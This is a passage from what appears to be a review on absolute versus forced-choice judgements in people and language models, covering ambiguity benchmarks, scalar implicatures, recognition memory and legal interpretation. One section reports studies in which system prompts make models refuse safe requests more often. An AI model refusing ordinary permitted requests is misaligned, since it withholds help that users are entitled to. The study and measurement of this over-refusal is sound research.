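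*Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalysed published data and found that accuracy often depended strongly on whether the signal came first or second. The standard model, in which people pick the larger of two signals, predicts no such effect. A preference for one position lowers forced-choice accuracy, so position bias could have lowered the 76.0%.

Still, the rule can give a fair approximation. In a memory test in *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, younger adults got 84% right in forced choice. In the yes/no version, they accepted 80% of the items they should have accepted and 35% of those they should have rejected, an accuracy of 72.5%. Those rates give a d′ of 1.23, from which the √2 rule predicts about 81% in forced choice. The rule accounts for roughly 8 points of the 11.5-point gap between the formats.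 The remaining 3 points are weak evidence of a real difference, because the calculation uses group averages instead of each person's results.

### Rating answers and choosing among four

Cacioli made one of the few comparisons of language models' sensitivity in the two formats. The study used two instruction-trained models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the base version of Llama-3-8B, all small by current standards.

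In the first task, each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli treated the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the model's confidence rating, and measured how well these ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In the second task, the models chose among four given answers to 2,000 of the questions, for a total of 6,000 trials.

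The table compares the results at a temperature of 1. The predicted scores are what a judge with the rating sensitivity in the second column would get with four options, assuming independent evidence and curves of equal width.

| Model | Rating sensitivity (dₐ) | Predicted four-option score | Actual four-option score | Forced-choice sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.39 | 67% | 97.5% | 3.31 |
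| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.97 | 82% | 94.5% | 2.85 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.45 | 69% | 80.4% | 1.91 |

All three models did better in the forced choice than their ratings predict. The √2 rule cannot explain the difference, because the conversion to d′ already allows for the number of options. Cacioli reports an average gap of about 1.9 units across subject areas such as geography and science, but the overall figures in the table give gaps of 1.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for the three models.

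The size of the gap is uncertain partly because two models had nearly perfect scores, and at that level a few answers change d′ a lot. In a two-option test, a rise from 97.5% to 98.5% adds 0.30 to d′, whereas a rise from 75% to 76% adds less than 0.05. The rating sensitivities are also unstable. Mistral's AUC was 0.713, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.80 under the √2 relation, less than half the value in the table. Cacioli warns that Mistral's value depends on how the ratings are grouped, and prefers an estimate of about 1.5.

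More importantly, the two tasks used different wrong answers. The first compared a model's correct answers with its own mistakes, which are by nature probable under the model. The second used wrong answers that Cacioli chose to match the right one in subject and length. In a further test, Cacioli calculated the probabilities of fixed answers. The models' own mistakes were generally at least as probable as the correct answers, so sensitivity was about zero. With randomly chosen wrong answers, it rose to between 1.7 and 3.4, similar to the range in the forced choice. Changing the wrong answers can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the formats.

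Automatic scoring in the first task also marked about 30% of correct written answers as wrong, according to a human check, often because they were wordy or used a name missing from the answer key. These errors lower the rating sensitivity but can't occur when a model picks one of four options. No model in the first task gave a Yes/No verdict on a candidate, so even a precise estimate of the gap would be weak evidence about absolute judgement of readings. A better test would use the same correct and incorrect readings in both formats, and make them hard enough to keep scores well below the ceiling.

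### Prompts and the criterion

Several studies from autumn 2026 tested whether changing a prompt affects a model's criterion or its sensitivity. The difference matters for interpreting an improvement from a new prompt. If a prompt moves c from −1 to 0 for a judge with d′ = 1, the strict pair score rises from 28.8% to 47.8%, but the judge is no better at telling correct readings from incorrect ones.

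Laubrock tested this directly with German texts, using six base models and their post-trained versions. Some prompts stated that AI had written 20% of the texts, and others said 80%. The higher figure should make a judge more willing to answer "AI" but no better at telling the texts apart. On average, changing the figure shifted the criterion by 1.19 and d′ by 0.14. In 24 of 72 comparisons the criterion did not move at all, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for a clean test, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. Swapping the order of the two answers in the question also affected the criterion (0.78) more than d′ (0.16).

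The size of the shift was hard to predict. An ideal judge would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI" for every text when moving from 20% to 80%. The models with only their first training shifted by 0.18 to 1.40. After further training, five of the six shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the amount varied considerably between texts. A tester who writes "most of these interpretations are wrong" in a prompt may therefore change the verdicts far more than the statement justifies.

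Safety instructions have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests, counting a refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and a refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. They varied the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. The average criterion fell from 0.55 under prompts that emphasised answering to 0.30 under prompts that emphasised refusing, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. At a d′ of 2.4, this shift raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

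More explicit instructions also made the models readier to refuse, while average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Some prompts did affect sensitivity, with average d′ at 2.46 for prompts that emphasised answering and 2.25 for prompts that emphasised evidence. The evidence is thinner for the strongest models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten.

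Dong and colleagues asked 44 models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Most models with a measurable criterion said Yes too rarely. The researchers tested 16 models further, and nearly all remained reluctant to say Yes when the question used other words, such as "appropriate" or "the right tool". But when the researchers asked instead whether using the tool was a mistake, four models still mostly answered No, which suggests that their apparent caution was largely a preference for the word "No".

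The same researchers also changed the criterion without changing the prompt. They added a fixed pattern to four models' internal activations to make them say Yes more often, then trained each model to imitate its altered copy. The criterion moved towards Yes in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity. AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five outside benchmarks where it could be calculated. The researchers had chosen alterations that left sensitivity nearly unchanged, so the result shows only that the two can move separately. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion.

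In Cacioli's study, unlike Laubrock's, instructions to answer more liberally or more cautiously did not shift the criterion in an orderly way. The cautious instruction moved it by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Raising the temperature changed both measures. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, the AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 as the temperature went from 0.1 to 2, even though the share of correct answers fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Cacioli's models wrote the answers whose probabilities served as evidence, so changing the prompt or temperature could change the answers themselves. Laubrock's models judged fixed texts, which is closer to judging a reading the tester supplies.

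## People whose results differ between the two formats

People can also do well in one format and badly in the other. Young children accept a weak description when they hear it alone but prefer a stronger one when they hear both. One patient with brain damage judged single pictures poorly but performed normally when choosing between two. Adults offered more money for one of two dictionaries when they saw each alone, but more for the other when they saw both together. These cases show what can cause a gap between the formats in a judge whose abilities researchers can check in other ways, but they are not evidence about how language models work.

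### Children and the word "some"

Suppose a mouse picks up all five carrots in a pile, and someone says, "The mouse picked up some of the carrots." The sentence is true, because a mouse that took all the carrots took some of them. But adults usually take it to mean that the mouse left some behind, since otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature. Similarly, "John ate cake or ice cream" suggests that John didn't eat both. Each sentence has a weaker reading, which allows for "all" or "both", and a stronger reading, which rules it out.

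Chierchia, Crain and colleagues (2001), in *The Acquisition of Disjunction*, tested children in both formats. When both A and B were true, adults always rejected the statement "A or B", but many children accepted it. When asked which of two statements was the better description, the children showed that they knew "A and B" was more informative. One explanation is that some children lack the mental resources to apply the implicature ("or" implies "not both") to a single statement. To reject "A or B", a child has to think of "A and B" unprompted and notice that the speaker avoided it, whereas the paired test supplies the alternative.

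The paired test also requires less of children, because a child can prefer the more informative statement without ever inferring from "or" that "and" is false. *At the Semantics/Pragmatics Interface in Child Language* therefore claims that the children have the prerequisites for the implicature, which is weaker than claiming that they compute it.

*Children interpret disjunction as conjunction* proposes a different explanation, that children take "or" to mean "and". This would explain why a child accepts "A or B" when both are true. It would not explain why the child prefers "A and B" in the paired test, since both sentences would mean the same thing to the child. That preference would need another source, such as "and" being the more common word.

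Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, argue that children notice when a true statement is weaker than it could be but don't consider it bad enough to call wrong. They ran three experiments with the same stories and sentences but different groups of children, mostly aged five. In the first, 20 children and 20 adults helped a cartoon character, Mr. Caveman, learn English by telling him whether his answers were right. Some of his answers were true but under-informative, such as "some of the carrots" when the mouse had taken them all, or "the triangle" when a dog had painted a triangle and a heart. Adults objected to all of these answers, but children rejected only 29%. Both groups judged almost all the false and fully informative answers correctly.

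In the second experiment, 18 children rewarded each answer with a small, big or huge strawberry. They gave these rewards:

| Mr. Caveman's answer | Small | Big | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 7.5% | 0% | 92.5% |
| True but under-informative | 10% | 87% | 3% |
| False | 97.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Sixteen of the 18 children consistently gave under-informative answers the middle reward, and the other two usually gave them the lowest. All 18 children therefore distinguished these answers from fully informative ones.

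When compared in pairs, the rewards separate informative from under-informative answers much better than the right/wrong judgements did. If one reward for each kind of answer is drawn at random from the table, the informative answer has the larger reward about 91% of the time, counting ties as half. In the first experiment, the children's balanced accuracy at accepting informative answers and rejecting under-informative ones was at most 65%. On this account, the children in the first experiment had a criterion lenient enough to accept under-informative answers along with good ones.

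Individual results from the first experiment also suggest that children differ in their threshold for rejecting an answer. For sentences with "some", 13 of the 20 children rejected at most one of the six under-informative answers, and four rejected at least five. Random guessing would mostly have produced scores in between. Adults seemed to find the choice between right and wrong awkward too. Some objected indirectly, with replies such as "yes, but he also painted the heart". If these replies count as acceptances, the adults' rejection rate falls from 100% to 88% for "some" and to 67% for sentences like the one about the triangle.

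The strawberry ratings are evidence against the idea that children need to hear the stronger statement, because the children heard only the weaker one and still marked it down. They may have inferred from the middle strawberry that some answers were only partly good, but they still had to work out which ones. Younger children could still have the difficulty that Chierchia and colleagues describe. *Scalar Implicatures in Child Language* (Foppolo, Guasti and Chierchia, 2012) reports that children derive these implicatures as adults do from the age of six, while earlier work had found failures in children as old as 11. *Why children and adults sometimes (but not always) compute implicatures* (Guasti, Chierchia and colleagues) discusses the possibility that such failures depend on the demands of the experiment.

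In the third experiment, 15 children heard a sentence and picked the matching picture out of four. For "some of the carrots", the pictures showed three of five carrots, all five carrots, three of five pumpkins and all five pumpkins. The children chose the three carrots 83% of the time (chance was 25%) and did about as well with "all" (86%). For "some", they chose the picture of all five carrots, which made the sentence true but under-informative, only 7% of the time. An earlier study by Paterson and colleagues found a similar contrast with sentences such as "The woman is walking a dog". Children aged seven and eight rejected about 30% of under-informative sentences but chose the picture for the stronger reading about 85% of the time.

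Choosing between pictures is close to choosing between readings, but a child can pick the three-carrot picture without inferring "not all", just by noticing that "all" would have suited the other picture better. Katsos and Bishop accept that neither their judgement tasks nor their picture task can separate noticing this from making the full inference. They suggest asking children to change a scene until it matches the sentence, because the children then have no finished scene that a stronger sentence would have described better.

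They also discuss a study of ambiguous instructions by Robinson and Whittaker (1985). Six-year-olds heard instructions for finding one of three toy people, and some of the instructions did not identify a single toy. The children could point to a "mystery man" if they didn't know which toy to choose, and they did so 68% of the time. Yet 80% of the time they went on to say that the experimenter had told them enough. Most of these children evidently knew that they couldn't identify the toy, so asking them whether the message was adequate would have underestimated their ability to detect ambiguity.

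### Ratings and choices in linguistics

The linguists Jon Sprouse and Diogo Almeida (2017) compared four ways of asking adults how acceptable sentences sound: a forced choice, a numbered scale, a yes/no judgement, and magnitude estimation, in which people rate each sentence relative to a reference sentence. They tested 50 contrasts between sentence types and used the responses to simulate experiments with 5 to 100 participants. Forced choice was generally the most likely to detect a contrast, roughly as signal detection theory would predict.

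Forced choice doesn't show how acceptable either sentence is. If 20 people all notice the same slight awkwardness in one sentence, all 20 will choose the other, even if they would rate both 6 out of 7. They could be just as unanimous about two sentences they would rate 1 and 2. A unanimous choice shows only that the difference is easy to detect. Linguists who want to know how large the difference is, or whether both sentences are bad, need ratings.

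### Recognising similar pictures

Forced choice can also let people answer correctly using a kind of evidence that would not be enough for an absolute judgement. In a recognition memory test, people study a list of pictures and later have to tell them from new ones, called foils. In an old/new test, they judge one picture at a time, which is a form of absolute judgement. In a forced-choice test, they choose between a studied picture and a foil. Many psychologists think two processes contribute to recognition. Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, as when someone recognises a face but can't say from where. Recollection brings back details of the earlier encounter.

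In 2002, Holdstock and colleagues described YR, a patient with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. When the new pictures in a test closely resembled the studied ones, YR performed within the healthy range in a forced choice but was impaired in a yes/no test. One interpretation is that the damage had impaired recollection and left familiarity intact.

In *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, Wixted and Squire (2010) explain why similar foils matter. Suppose someone has studied the silhouette of a whale and now sees it beside a nearly identical one. Both seem familiar, but the studied whale seems slightly more so, and the difference is reliable enough to guide the choice. In an old/new test, the similar whale appears alone and seems familiar, so the person is likely to call it old. To avoid this mistake,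 the person must recollect the original and notice what has changed.

The formula for correlated evidence in the previous section shows how large this effect can be. If familiarity alone gives a sensitivity of d′ = 0.5, an unbiased judge gets 59.9% right in an old/new test. If the familiarity of each studied picture also has a correlation of 0.9 with that of its look-alike, the same judge gets 86.8% right in a forced choice. This gap of 27 points is far larger than the maximum of about 8 points for independent evidence. Pairing the studied whale with a foil that resembles some other studied picture removes the correlation, and the forced-choice score falls to 63.8%.

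The correlation also helps healthy people, so it can't fully explain why YR was impaired in only one format. The explanation must also assume that healthy people rely on recollection in the yes/no test, where familiarity is inadequate. YR would then lack something necessary for the yes/no test but not for the forced choice.

Later studies of groups of patients did not find the same pattern. Bayley and colleagues (2008) and Jeneson and colleagues (2010) tested five patients with hippocampal damage on both formats, using similar foils. Jeneson and colleagues also included pairs in which the foil resembled a different studied picture. The patients were impaired on every test, and pairing each picture with its look-alike did not especially help them. Wixted and Squire conclude that the hippocampus supports both familiarity and recollection. They suggest that YR may always have been better at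 one kind of test. In Jeneson and colleagues' study, 2 of the 14 healthy people were distinctly better than average at forced choice with similar foils but only average at old/new recognition. With so few people, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

A chance result on one test is a less likely explanation, because YR also did relatively well on old/new tests compared with free recall, which depends on recollection. A difference that existed before the injury could explain both results. However, an earlier study of eight people with mild cognitive impairment also found less impairment in forced choice, though it had no scans to show which parts of their brains were affected.

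The choice of patients may also explain some of the disagreement. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* criticises a series of studies by Squire and others in which the patients had problems with both familiarity and recollection. The researchers had selected people with extremely low scores on tests that included both recall and recognition, and six of the seven patients scored more than five standard deviations below normal on delayed memory. Selecting patients this way would tend to exclude anyone like YR. Squire also worked on the two group studies of forced choice, so the criticism may apply to those studies too.

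*Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory* reports different results from two analyses of the same nine patients. In the first, patients with a smaller hippocampus had worse recollection, and those with a smaller parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring region, had worse familiarity, which supports the view that the two regions have different functions. But when the researchers grouped the patients by which region was clearly damaged, hippocampal damage was associated with problems in both recollection and familiarity. YR's results therefore remain weak evidence about what the hippocampus does. The effect of similar foils is better supported, because it follows from the correlation between the two pictures and doesn't depend on which brain region produces familiarity.

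### Two dictionaries

Seeing a second option can also reverse a preference. In 1996, Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine buying a music dictionary and say how much they would pay. Some saw only one of the dictionaries below (separate evaluation), and others saw both (joint evaluation).

| | Entries | Condition | Average price, seen alone | Average price, seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
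| Dictionary A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| Dictionary B | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $20 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 10,000 means little to them, whereas a torn cover is obviously a fault. When the dictionaries are side by side, people can see that B has twice as many entries, and this matters more to them than its torn cover.

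A change of criterion could not produce this result. A stricter buyer might refuse both dictionaries but would still value A above B. Here the order reversed between separate and joint pricing. The children's rewards, by contrast, put the sentences in the same order as their choices. A tester who has both separate values and joint choices can compare the two orders to look for a change in how the judge weighs the attributes, although position bias or random error can also make them differ.

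The joint prices seem more sensible for someone who wants a reference book, because the second dictionary provides useful information about size. However, side-by-side comparison can also lead people to give too much weight to a difference that is easy to see but hardly matters in use. The same problem arises when model judges compare the style of two answers.

Separate values can also mislead because people judge different things by different standards. In 1999, Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 is and another to rate 221. The average rating was higher for 9, though presumably no one in either group believed that 9 is larger than 221. People seem to have compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with numbers in the hundreds.

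Prices are less open to this problem than ratings, since a dollar is worth the same whichever dictionary someone sees. But the torn cover may have led people to compare B with second-hand books and A with new ones. The lower price for B would then reflect both this difference and the difficulty of judging 20,000 entries. Telling everyone that music dictionaries usually have between 10,000 and 20,000 entries would help separate the two explanations. If the only problem was that people couldn't judge the number of entries, those who saw B alone should now offer more than those who saw A alone.

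## Whether a reading is possible and whether it is the better one

A reading is available if the text can mean it, and preferred if it is the more likely of the candidates. In an absolute judgement, a model can be asked "Can the text mean this?", which tests availability. If the text is ambiguous, the right answer may be Yes for both readings. In a forced choice, the model is asked "Which does it mean?", which tests preference and doesn't show whether the reading it didn't pick was also available. A model can therefore accept both readings separately and then pick one of them without contradicting itself.

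### Four kinds of item

The first three sentences below come from *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether models can detect ambiguity. The table shows whether each of two readings is available.

| Sentence | The man used it to see her | The woman had it |
|---|---|---|
| The man saw the woman with the telescope. | yes | yes |
| The man saw the woman with his own eyes. | yes | no |
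| The man saw the woman with the dress. | no | yes |
| The man saw the woman with some surprise. | no | no |

Two absolute judgements can give four combinations of answers, one for each row, while a forced choice can give only two answers. The model has to pick one candidate even for "some surprise", where both are wrong, and for "the telescope", where both are right.

Whether a reading counts as available also depends on how far-fetched it is allowed to be. The grammar allows a reading in which the man uses the dress to see the woman, which would be possible if "the dress" were a dress-shaped telescope. Karamolegkou and colleagues count the sentence as unambiguous because ordinary knowledge rules this reading out. A model that labels the sentence ambiguous may therefore just be applying a more lenient criterion than the researchers.

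Comparison scoring can hide whether a reading is available, even when the model is given each reading separately. A model that gives Yes a probability of 0.98 for one reading and 0.96 for the other gets the same result as one that gives 0.98 and 0.02. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) scored seven models this way on sentences like "Every child climbed a tree", which leaves open whether they all climbed the same tree. It measured how surprising a sentence was to each model under each interpretation, and recorded the less surprising interpretation as the model's preference. It also analysed the surprise values themselves, which show how strong a preference is, but no particular value marks the point where a reading stops being available.

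Rating each reading on a scale keeps more information. In a 2026 research competition, systems read a short story containing a word with several senses and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 5, how plausible people would find one of those senses. Each sense is rated separately, so two senses of the same word can both get a 4. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that five people rated each item, and that a prediction counts as accurate if it is within one standard deviation of their average. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.4% for GPT-4o, and a correlation of 0.73 with the average human ratings. The accuracy measure is lenient when people disagree. If the five ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, predictions of 2, 3 and 4 all count as accurate.

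### Pronouns with one right answer

In many tests the context leaves only one sensible reading, so the possible reading is also the better one. The best-known examples are Winograd schemas, which are pairs of pronoun puzzles. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A model that picks the trophy both times gets only one of the two sentences right, so it fails the pair.

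Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, compared scoring by sentence with scoring by pair, which is a strict pair score. They used the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 sentences written by experts, and WinoGrande, a larger set written by crowd workers. These are their results for a model called RoBERTa-large:

| | Sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 25% |
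| Winograd Schema Challenge, after training on WinoGrande | 89.71% | 79.41% |
| WinoGrande, after training on WinoGrande | 71.49% | 58.45% |
| WinoGrande with a hidden word, without that training | 54.86% | 12.50% |

The trained model's scores drop mostly because the chance level is lower. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, it scores 43% by sentence and 45% by pair on WinoGrande. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, its score falls from 79% by sentence to 73% by pair.

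Clues in the materials are a bigger problem. Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the sentences, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The trained model still got 40.35% of the Winograd Schema Challenge pairs right. People could not solve these puzzles properly, so the model must have used associations between words or remembered the originals. In one item, "unnecessary" is more strongly associated with crutches than with ankles. Scoring by pair does not remove a clue that reveals both answers.

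For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the final word. The model had to choose between "large" and "small" after "the trophy is too", and again after "the brown suitcase is too". On WinoGrande, it got both sentences right in 12.5% of pairs. Elazar and colleagues describe the WinoGrande results as random, but random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. The two scores together imply that the model chose the same word both times in about 85% of pairs, getting exactly one sentence right, and got both wrong in about 3%.

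When the model changed its word, it was therefore right about 82% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a set of 144 pairs, with 18 changes in the right direction and 4 in the wrong one. Guessing would do this well only about 0.2% of the time. RoBERTa-large seems to have had a little relevant information that its preference for particular words mostly hid, as happened with the image models on Winoground. It is a small model by current standards, so the result now matters mainly for how to score such tests.

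In other sentences, the pronoun could refer to either noun. *Correct-Detect* (2025) gave people and models both kinds of sentence and a scale of answers from one noun to the other, with "ambiguous" in the middle. People chose "ambiguous" much more often when the context did not settle which noun was meant, but the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 shifted far less. A test with only two options would not have shown this difference.

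### AmbiEnt

In April 2023, Liu and colleagues published AmbiEnt, the dataset that includes "John and Anna are married". They present their tests as the first to evaluate whether general language models can recognise ambiguity and separate the possible meanings. AmbiEnt has 1,645 examples, each pairing a sentence with a second statement that may follow from it, contradict it or do neither. In 35.2% of the examples, the answer depends on the reading, and these count as ambiguous. The researchers wrote or collected 142 examples, and InstructGPT, an earlier language model, generated the other 1,503. Linguistics students labelled the generated examples, and the researchers then checked the labels.

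The main test of recognition used the four true/false statements about each reading. GPT-4 did best, with 63.0% correct, where chance was 50%. The five other models got between 49.6% and 57.8%. GPT-4 answered all four statements correctly for only 2.5% of readings, below the 6.25% expected from guessing. If its errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 16%, so its answers must have conflicted systematically. For 76% of pairs of readings, it marked as true both that the sentence may mean each one and that it can only mean each one.

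Two simple strategies would produce the same contradiction:

| Statement about an available reading | Correct answer | Always answer True | Answer as if asked "Is this the meaning?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence may mean this | True | True | True |
| It does not necessarily mean this | True | True | False |
| It cannot mean this | False | True | False |
| It can only mean this | False | True | True |

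Both strategies score 50% and never get all four statements right. The first is a bias towards answering yes. The second accepts each reading when it appears but ignores the possibility of another. GPT-4 scored 63%, so it can't have followed either strategy all the time. Still, its low score is better evidence of trouble with "only" and "necessarily" than of an inability to see that both readings are available, because it had accepted both in the 76% of pairs where it contradicted itself.

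The true/false test couldn't measure sensitivity, because every reading in it was available. The human test included wrong readings. Crowd workers saw three candidates together, usually two true readings and a distractor, and marked each as possible or not. They accepted 96.7% of the true readings and 46.7% of the distractors. Accepting a distractor was not always a mistake, because the researchers made the distractors by translating the sentence into Yoruba and back, which sometimes preserves the meaning. The workers' 96.7% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 63.0%, because they never had to judge whether a sentence "can only mean" something. It does show that people easily recognise both readings once they see them.

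In a harder test, the models had to write out the readings themselves and say how each affected the second statement. Crowd workers judged 32% of GPT-4's attempts correct, while they confirmed the readings and labels in AmbiEnt itself 89.7% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models take several readings into account without being asked about them. They sampled 100 continuations of each unambiguous paraphrase, then measured how much less likely the continuations became after the ambiguous sentence. For a sentence a, a reading d and continuations c sampled after d, the measure is the average of

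log P(c | d) − log P(c | a).

A low value means that the model gives similar probabilities to continuations whether they follow the ambiguous sentence or the reading. The researchers also computed this value for a distractor, which they made by replacing a noun in the original sentence with another, such as "school" with "library". A model passed an item if every true reading had a lower value than the distractor. FLAN-T5 passed 81.0% of items, against a chance level of 32.8%, even though it got only 56.4% on the true/false statements and wrote no correct sets of readings. The researchers could not run this test on GPT-4 because its provider did not supply the necessary probabilities.

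The contrast suggests that FLAN-T5 has information that its answers don't show, but a model can pass the continuation test without detecting any ambiguity. Text that follows a sentence about a school will probably mention schools under either reading, and text that follows the distractor will mention libraries. A stricter test would use a distractor on the same topic with a meaning the sentence can't have.

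None of these tests was a forced choice between two readings, so AmbiEnt can't show whether GPT-4 would have done better at choosing a reading than at judging one.

### Ambiguity tests since 2025

In newer tests, models still often fail to report ambiguity. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, used both absolute judgement and forced choice, but asked about whole sentences rather than readings. Twelve open models judged whether single Chinese sentences were ambiguous, and which of two sentences was more likely to cause ambiguity. The models saw every pair in both orders.

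On the researchers' own dataset of 5,712 sentences, the models got 42.5% to 62.7% right with single sentences and 50.6% to 55.8% with pairs. Most of the single sentences were unambiguous, so a model that always answered "No" would have got 57.7% right. Only two models did better than that. Many models strongly favoured one answer, such as "Yes" or "1". These preferences probably explain the wider range for single sentences, since the researchers ran each pair in both orders, which balances them out.

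Preferences of this kind can't explain the results on a second dataset, CHAmbi, where nine of the twelve models scored below 50% on pairs. Gemma3-1B scored only 26.2%. When the order of the sentences is balanced, a model can score this low only if it consistently favours the unambiguous one. Gemma3-1B could therefore tell the sentences apart, but it may have been responding to a difference other than ambiguity, such as length or unusual wording.

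Letting the models reason in writing before answering made their answers more balanced in most cases, but the task remained hard. Qwen3-32B's written reasoning also shows how judging which reading is more likely can interfere with judging whether both are possible. One Chinese phrase can mean either "all damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery". The model wrote out both readings, decided that the first was more likely, and concluded that the phrase was not ambiguous. Mo and colleagues call this premature resolution and list it as one of three common kinds of failure, but they do not report how often it happened.

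The same researchers had models translate each ambiguous sentence into English 50 times. One Chinese sentence can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Before it was trained to follow instructions, Qwen3-8B produced the first meaning in 36% of its translations and the second in 46%. Afterwards, it produced the first every time, while the larger Qwen3-14B produced the second every time. Instruction training may have strengthened a preference without removing the other reading. Even as a measure of preference, 50 translations with the same meaning don't rule out that the model would give the other meaning up to about 6% of the time.

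*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested more directly whether models could handle the readings they leave out. The models turned questions into database queries, and an ambiguous question needs a different query for each reading. For example, a company's "biggest customers" could be those who order most often or those who spend the most. When the researchers spelled out a reading that a model had missed, the model produced the right result 49% to 66% of the time. Even when a model could answer every unambiguous version of a question, it gave all the readings of the original only 12% to 28% of the time.

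The models can therefore carry out the other interpretation in many of the cases where they omitted it. But the unambiguous question supplies that interpretation, which they might not have found unaided. Some models may also have noticed the ambiguity and assumed that the user wanted only one answer. Asking the models to list every interpretation would help to separate these explanations.

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of ambiguity that don't appear in their answers. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous. On the sentences with ambiguous grammar, average accuracy ranged from 36% to 52.5%, and the most accurate model almost always answered Yes. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two of the models, using 142 variants of the telescope sentence. The classifiers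 were about 90% accurate. But the ambiguous variants contained words like "telescope" and "binoculars", while the unambiguous ones contained words like "book" and "dress". A classifier could have learned to recognise words for optical instruments, so the result is weak evidence that the models represent ambiguity itself.

### The ordinary meaning of legal texts

US judges often interpret a law or contract by asking how ordinary speakers would understand it, and some have asked a language model. Judge Kevin Newsom, for example, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer, and that most critics question only whether the model can supply it. If ordinary speakers are divided, a single answer gives the preferred reading and leaves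 out the other.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's answer depends on the format of the question. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance claims and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some versions asked for yes or no, others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and two offered "covered" and "not covered" as options A and B, in either order. Because the options are opposite verdicts rather than two readings that might both be available, a consistent model should reach the same verdict in every format.

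The models gave the same verdict in all nine formats in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This figure understates how consistent the stronger models were, because a single differing answer excludes a scenario from the count. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in all nine formats on 5 of the 138 scenarios, but in at least seven formats on 125. Some formats were also confusing, such as one that asked whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered.

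The order of the options had a clear effect. Across all the models, the verdict differed from the majority of the nine formats 39% of the time when "covered" came first and 24% of the time when "not covered" came first. With the plain yes/no question, it differed 9% of the time. This doesn't show that yes/no questions are more accurate, because seven of the nine formats used yes/no answers and so had more influence on the majority.

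The researchers also compared the models with people, using an earlier survey with about 30 responses per scenario. GPT-4's probabilities for the yes/no question predicted the majority human verdict 83% of the time, after the researchers had set the cut-off using the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. In one format, Llama-70B-Instruct nearly always answered "not covered", but its probabilities were still weakly related to the human answers, which threshold scoring would have missed.

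Most of these models had little training beyond learning to follow instructions, and all are now well behind the best available. According to Purushothama and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to prompt changes but still did not match human judgements closely. Reasoning can also make a model consider too many readings. In *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, more reasoning lowered scores on a legal classification task because models interpreted ambiguous terms too broadly. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, did better than GPT-5. Qwen3-32B made the opposite mistake when it dismissed an available reading.

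If people disagree about a term, a more informative test compares the spread of their answers with that of the model's. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate each of the 2,835 participants in a survey about the word "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and human answers. This supports using models to estimate public opinion about a word, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the distributions match, and the survey covered only one word. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked 25 questions about what is reasonable in law and found that models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less.

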